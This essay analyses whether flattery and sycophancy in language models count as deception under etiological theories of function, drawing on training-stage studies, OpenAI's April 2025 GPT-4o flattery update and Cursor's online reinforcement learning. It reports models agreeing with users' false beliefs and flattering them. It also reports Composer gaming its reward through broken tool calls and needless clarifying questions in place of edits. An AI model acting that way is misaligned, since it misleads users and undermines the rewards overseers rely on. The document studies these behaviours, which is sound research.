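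In some other tests, pretrained models give in more readily when a user disagrees. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 lines of models. They wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question themselves, then had the user disagree. Most lines already gave in before post-training. This may differ from Yao and colleagues' main results because there were only two possible verdicts, so an objection to one pointed to the other. Yao and colleagues' pretrained models also gave in on a set of two-option questions.

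The phases of training also overlap. In OLMo 3, developers added examples of instructions and responses late in pretraining. A contrary opinion initially made the model 24 percentage points more likely to reverse its verdict, but within 2,000 steps this effect had grown to 59 points. In another model, Apertus, the main increase came with instruction tuning.

Huang and Cai found that post-training has more influence than pretraining over which questions a model gives way on. In one example, the user has put peanuts in cookies for a friend who is deathly allergic to nuts. The chance that Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict rose from 12% to 94% when it was given a contrary opinion. To see where such weak points come from, Huang and Cai tried to predict them from other checkpoints. They used a scale where 0 means no help beyond how each checkpoint answers without pressure, and 1 means perfect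 prediction. For stated opinions, the same model's checkpoint after preference training scored 0.85 to 0.98, while the pretrained model it came from scored at most 0.15.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on each of three models at every major stage of training. After instruction tuning, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that preference training did not create most of the sycophancy in these models. But the models are fairly small, and what sustained their sycophancy is a separate question.

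### Whether agreement survived because it misled

When a model agrees with a false belief that a user already holds, the agreement can make the user think that an independent source has confirmed it. The agreement resembles what an honest adviser would say after checking, which fits Artiga and Paternotte's idea of deception as mimicry, but the agreement's function still depends on why training kept it.

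In pretraining, a model's tendency to agree can persist because an answer stated earlier in a passage often predicts the answer given later. This can happen without anyone being misled. In instruction tuning, the model agrees because the example responses do, so the function of its agreement depends partly on why those examples were included.

Yang and colleagues note that many of the instruction-tuning examples were written by other models that had already been through preference training. Suppose one of those models agreed with mistaken people because its reviewers had taken agreement as confirmation that they were right. A new model trained on its responses may then copy a deceptive habit, even if nobody was misled during the new model's own training. On a modern-history theory, the habit would eventually lose its deceptive function unless misleading someone earned further rewards, because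 instruction tuning rewards matching the examples regardless of their effect on readers.

The effect of preference training is harder to judge from changes in the score. In the preference data for all three models, Yang and colleagues found that the winning responses activated a pattern inside the model associated with sycophancy more strongly than the losing ones did. Preference training may therefore have favoured sycophancy even where the overall score fell, much as selection favoured the Doves' way of avoiding injury while Doves became rarer.

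An increase in a behavior during training also doesn't prove that training selected for it. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 11.7 percentage points more often after a final stage of reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. If those rewards didn't depend on whether the model agreed with users, the increase was a side effect.

Reviewers can clearly prefer agreement without being misled by it. They might know that the user is wrong and still reward a polite response. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how people perceive the responses. Sharma and colleagues found that convincing wrong responses can beat correct ones, which suggests that some reviewers were misled, but the case for calling agreement deceptive remains incomplete.

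The table shows what each theory implies about several possible histories, assuming each phase lasts for a significant period of training. The unrestricted theory is an etiological theory like Millikan's, on which a function from past selection never lapses. "Yes" means the output has the function of misleading, so it is deceptive when it misleads.

| History of the output | Unrestricted theory | Modern-history theories | Continuing-usefulness theory |
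|---|---|---|---|
| A guess or agreement after pretraining that rewarded only matching text | No | No | No |
| Either output after instruction tuning on examples that nobody chose for their misleading effect | No | No | No |
| Either output after RLHF in which misled reviewers preferred it to its rivals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same guess after a later phase with an accurate right-or-wrong grader | Yes | No | No |
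| Agreement that once won by misleading reviewers and still pleases them that way, but now has almost no rivals | Yes | No for Godfrey-Smith, yes for Griffiths if his longer period includes the earlier selection | Yes |
| Agreement that misleads reviewers but never had a rival in RLHF | No | No for Godfrey-Smith, yes for Griffiths if rivals were missing only by chance | No |

Modern-history and continuing-usefulness theories handle the later graded phase better than the unrestricted theory. Suppose a developer trains a model for a long time with a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, until it guesses only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. The remaining guesses have survived training because they are usually right, so a wrong one that misleads a user is better described as an error than as deception. The unrestricted theory would still count it as deceptive, because careless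 reviewers once rewarded guesses for making the model seem to know.

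## How functions change when a deployed model is updated

After releasing a model, the developer may leave the weights alone, train them further, bring back an older version, train a new model on the old one's answers, or keep retraining on people's reactions. Flattery is a useful test case because OpenAI has documented an update that increased it. Suppose a model praises weak essays and bad business plans, and RLHF gave this habit the function of pleasing people. To find the praise's function after a change, we need to know what the later model copied from the earlier one, what selection has favoured since, and whether a significant period of training has passed, meaning one long enough for the praise to have decayed if it went unrewarded.

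### When the weights stay fixed

Most released models stay the same between updates. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (2026) explains that developers adjust the weights before release, so telling a model in a chat that it did a good job doesn't change them. Praise has whatever function it had at release in every copy the developer runs.

Griffiths's measure of recency implies that this function can't lapse while no training occurs. His evolutionarily significant period depends on how many variants we would expect to arise, and fixed weights give us no reason to expect any. He counts the useless eyes of cave fish as vestiges even if the fish happen to have no mutations, but those fish go on breeding, so we would expect mutations. Fixed weights are more like wheat seeds kept in a freezer for fifty years, whose traits have not become vestigial because no generations have passed. If users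 grow tired of praise while the weights are fixed, the praise still has the function of pleasing them, even though it fails to do so.

If Godfrey-Smith measured recency in years, all the outputs of a model that was never updated, even its most accurate answers, would eventually lose their functions. He should therefore measure recency in updates as well.

On Schwartz's theory, a trait might lose its function without any further training, because it must also have been useful recently. Pleasing users can help a released model survive, in that people keep using it and so the developer keeps offering it. If this counts as being useful, the model's praise keeps its function as long as it wins users over, and loses it some time after they tire of it, even though no weights have changed.

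Users may find that a model's praise helps them through a stressful week, but this new use alone does not give the praise a new function. Grzankowski and colleagues give the example of WD-40, which likewise does not gain a new function just from being put to a new use.

### Choosing between versions

A developer can select a habit without training, by keeping a version of the model that has it and dropping one that doesn't. Griffiths's account of artifacts covers choices of this kind. A designer usually thinks of several alternatives and picks one for what it seems able to do, so the competition is hypothetical and includes only designs that somebody has thought of. For example, the winged keel was not among the designs Maori canoe designers had to consider, so they did not reject it.

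On this account, an artifact's fitness is its propensity to be reproduced relative to the alternatives, not how well it does its job. The two usually go together, since people copy corkscrews that remove corks. But Griffiths thinks an artifact's intended use is its function only because fulfilling that use gets the artifact reproduced.

Modern-history theories seem to leave out features that never worked. Designers gave some old racing cars a tapered tail to reduce drag, but it didn't, and neither did the tails of the earlier designs it came from. Griffiths replies that the alternative designs competed in an imagined environment made up of the designer's beliefs, where the tail performed well. Natural selection can't produce a case like this, because it acts only on what a trait really does.

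Artifacts also lose their functions, as with the stone features left over from building in wood. In another of Griffiths's examples, people copy a tool in jade as a religious offering, and the shape that balanced the original becomes a vestige. Nobody works with the jade copy, so balance no longer explains why carvers keep the shape.

Developers make both kinds of choice. One who releases a warmer model because she expects warmth to help people learn has selected it in an imagined environment, as the designer of the racing car did. Another might run an A/B test, giving each of two versions to some of his users and keeping the one they like better. This resembles making tools by trial and error, since he compares real alternatives by what they actually do. A single decision can also involve both kinds of choice, with a different reason behind each. For example, a developer may keep a flattering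 version because he thinks it more helpful, when users preferred it in the test only because they enjoyed the praise.

When developers choose one version of a model over another, they keep all its traits, useful or not. If a version wins a test because it answers faster, its flattery stays too, but this choice gives the flattery no function. A test that compares whole versions can't show whether flattery contributed to the win, because that depends on whether the version would still have won without it.

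### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. It published an account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

| Date (2025) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
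| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour fell short, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, was a quick way to reduce this behaviour. Prompts don't change a model's weights, so the new one couldn't alter the function that training had given to flattery.

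During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and adds that changes to the model's memory and to the freshness of its data may have contributed. In its first post, which was less specific, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that it ordinarily uses thumbs ratings to shape its models. Earlier versions may have used the ratings less directly, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in either post.

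Some invented numbers show how a new signal can weaken an old one. Say that the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 points and a flattering one 0.4, while thumbs ratings give the frank answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

0.3w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.2.

Flattery therefore wins when w is above 0.4. The primary signal still favours frankness as clearly as before, but it counts for less.

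#### Before, during and after

Before the update, flattery may already have had the function of pleasing people. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and one training signal can reward a habit while another suppresses it. But this is a guess, because OpenAI has not published what reward flattery received in earlier versions.

The case for that function is much stronger in the updated model. If thumbs ratings made flattering answers more likely because people liked those answers, flattery was for pleasing people on Godfrey-Smith's, Griffiths's and Schwartz's theories. OpenAI's decision to release the model may have selected flattery a second time. The company's usual evaluations looked good, and the small group who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had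 no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' response. If those users liked the model partly for its flattery, flattery helped to get it released.

Another possibility is that flattery spread only because the primary signal, which had kept it in check, became weaker. In that case, the increase would not show that flattery had earned any new reward. OpenAI says that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and likely amplified the shift, so ratings probably did contribute, but OpenAI does not say how much.

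Pleasing people and misleading them are different functions. If a model calls someone's business plan brilliant, he might click thumbs-up because he takes the praise for an honest judgement, or because he enjoys it even without believing it. The praise would have a deceptive function only in the first case. As with confident guesses, researchers could distinguish the two by telling some raters that the model praises obviously bad plans just as warmly, then comparing their ratings with those of raters who weren't told.

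The people who used the update between 24 and 29 April can't have given its flattery this function, since training had finished before they saw it, though their reactions affected what came next. Returning to the earlier version required no training either. OpenAI put back weights that had never been through the update, so their flattery had whatever function it had before 24 April. OpenAI had switched between two sets of weights with different histories, so the function of pleasing raters did not lapse and an older function did not return. If OpenAI kept a copy of the withdrawn weights, flattery in that copy still has the function it acquired in training.

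But OpenAI had now compared the restored version with a real alternative and brought it back because its responses were more balanced. On Griffiths's account of artifacts, those responses could have gained a new function, even though the weights were the same, since they were in use again partly because they did not flatter. The decision put the older version back in front of some 500 million weekly users, so it may be enough selection for this even though it was only one decision.

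The theories would disagree if a developer restored a version after five years in storage. Griffiths would treat it like the frozen wheat, so its outputs would have kept their functions. On Schwartz's theory, the outputs would have lost those functions and would regain them only once they had been useful again.

### Successors that copy weights or answers

Further tuning starts with a complete copy of the old weights, so the new version inherits the old version's praise and the function of that praise. If the new rewards don't depend on praise, any praise that survives for a significant period becomes a vestige, as unrewarded guesses would.

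But successive versions of a product are not always related in this way. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving new post-training, and it describes post-training as starting from a pretrained base model. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding model Composer 2.5 on the same openly available checkpoint as Composer 2. If a developer goes back to a shared base each time, the new version is the old one's sibling rather than its offspring. It inherits the functions that pretraining established, but none from the old version's post-training. Starting again can therefore remove a deceptive habit's function at once, without a significant period having to pass, because the new weights never had the habit.

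If both versions flatter people, the flattery may have arisen separately in each because the developer used similar rewards, much as fish in two caves can lose their eyes independently. But the new version may also have copied the old one's answers. The example responses that OpenAI uses for fine-tuning come from "humans or existing models". Copied praise may inherit the function of pleasing people. It will eventually become a vestige, like the shape of the jade tool, if training rewards only matching the examples. If the developer chooses examples because testers enjoyed them, the praise keeps its old function.

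A model can also learn from its own answers instead of an older model's. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 partly on what the same model did after being given a hint. i-SCOOP, an online publication, describes a case where the model calls a tool that does not exist. Training inserts a reminder of the available tools near the mistake, then shifts the model's behaviour without the reminder towards its behaviour with the reminder. A correct call learned this way has no long history of earning rewards. Its function comes more from the developers, who chose the hint because it prevents failed calls, so the call resembles a well-designed part more than an inherited trait.

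### Retraining on users' reactions

Cursor also retrains models on how people respond to them. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company trains it on accepted and rejected suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance therefore earns on average

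0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new checkpoint and collect data for the next training step.

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions per request as before, and nearly all the suggestions that disappeared were ones they would have rejected. This real case resembles the Doves. Suggestions became rarer, but the remaining ones persist because programmers accept them, so being accepted is still part of their function.

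Users may accept a suggestion that looks right but contains a bug. Later work on Composer, which carries out longer coding tasks, also looked at what happens after users accept an edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cursor can release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens of interaction into reward signals, adjusts the weights and tests the model before release. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Users have had more chance to find faults in an edit that stays in their code than in one they have only just accepted.

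This kind of training also gave some familiar outputs surprising functions. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. A discarded example has no direct effect on the weights, but training on valid attempts that failed made those attempts less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely. Broken calls could therefore spread even though no update included one. They persisted because they avoided a negative reward, although they looked like malfunctions. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

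The second example is closer to deception. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and asking a clarifying question instead of editing carried no penalty for bad code. Composer began to ask questions in place of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues write that the model recognised it would not be punished for code it didn't write, but selection could produce this pattern without that recognition.

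A clarifying question suggests that the model needs information, which was presumably often untrue here. On the facts reported, the questions were still not functionally deceptive. They avoided the penalty because they contained no code, and would have avoided it even if every user had known the model didn't need the information. Their function had changed from resolving an ambiguity to avoiding a penalty, or had come to include both, though their wording could have stayed the same.

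Retraining of this kind is still unusual. Jain says that most other companies train on fixed datasets or paid reviewers' judgements and release new models every few months. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) describes AI labs as still throwing away their most valuable data.

The table returns to flattery that RLHF selected for pleasing people. It assumes that Godfrey-Smith, like Griffiths, measures recency in updates.

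| Case | What the later model copies | What selection favours | Godfrey-Smith and Griffiths: is flattery still for pleasing people? | Schwartz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights stay fixed | All the weights | Nothing, unless the developer compares versions | Yes | Only while it still helps keep the model in service |
| Further tuning that ignores flattery | The old weights, as a starting point | Whatever the new rewards favour | Until a significant period has passed | Until its usefulness is no longer recent |
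| Return to an earlier version | The earlier weights | The version that the developer prefers | Yes, if it was when the version was withdrawn | Yes after a short gap, but not straight after a long one |
| New model trained on old answers | The answers, not the weights | Matching the answers | At first, but not after a significant period | At first, but not once its usefulness is no longer recent |
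| Continual retraining on ratings | The previous checkpoint's weights | Whatever people reward | Yes while ratings select for it, and for a significant period afterwards | Yes while it earns good ratings, and for a while afterwards |

Under Buller's theory, which has no time limit, flattery has this function in all five cases, provided that copying answers counts as inheritance. Under theories based on present contribution, flattery has the function only while it still benefits the model, regardless of what happened in training.

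### Whether such functions are too unstable

Functions that change with every update might seem useless for judging outputs. We don't normally expect a thing's function to change so often. The same compliment could be deceptive before an update and innocent after it, even though its wording and its effect on the reader were the same and the reader might not know about the update.

Griffiths designed his account to stop functions from coming and going with temporary changes, and the significant period has the same effect here. If each of Tab's cycles is one update, Cursor makes 12 to 16 updates a day. Making 2,300 updates, the invented figure used earlier, would then take five to six months for Tab and, at one update every five hours, about 16 months for Composer. Both models learn from very large batches, which may give each update a larger effect, but frequent releases don't have to cause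 frequent losses of function.

This delay also makes sense if a function is meant to explain why a behaviour is there. If Cursor corrected the reward for clarifying questions on a Monday, Composer would still ask too many on Tuesday because the old reward had favoured them. Saying that the questions had already lost the function of avoiding a penalty would ignore that reason. Likewise, a developer who has just stopped rewarding flattery can't say the next morning that the remaining flattery is an accident.

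The delay applies only to losing functions. A new reward can add a function well before the old ones are lost, so the outputs of a frequently retrained model may accumulate several. Having several functions makes it harder to say what an output is for, but we can still ask whether misleading people is one of them. Etiological theorists need an account of how functions end in any case, and Leahy and Huber (2017) developed one in *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory* to answer an objection from supporters of a rival theory.

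Griffiths's reply doesn't help with the GPT-4o update, where a compliment's function could change from one day to the next. But the function didn't fluctuate within either version. The Friday and Tuesday compliments came from different weights, and only one set had been through an additional phase of training. A reader who can't tell the compliments apart is like a capuchin that hears an alarm call and can't tell whether the caller has seen a predator or wants the listener's food.

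Some updates might be strong enough to eliminate a habit they didn't reward. The significant period would then be shorter than a single release, and functions could change with each one. But a habit that survived such an update would have survived because of what the update rewarded, so assigning it a new function would reflect a real change in why the model still has it.
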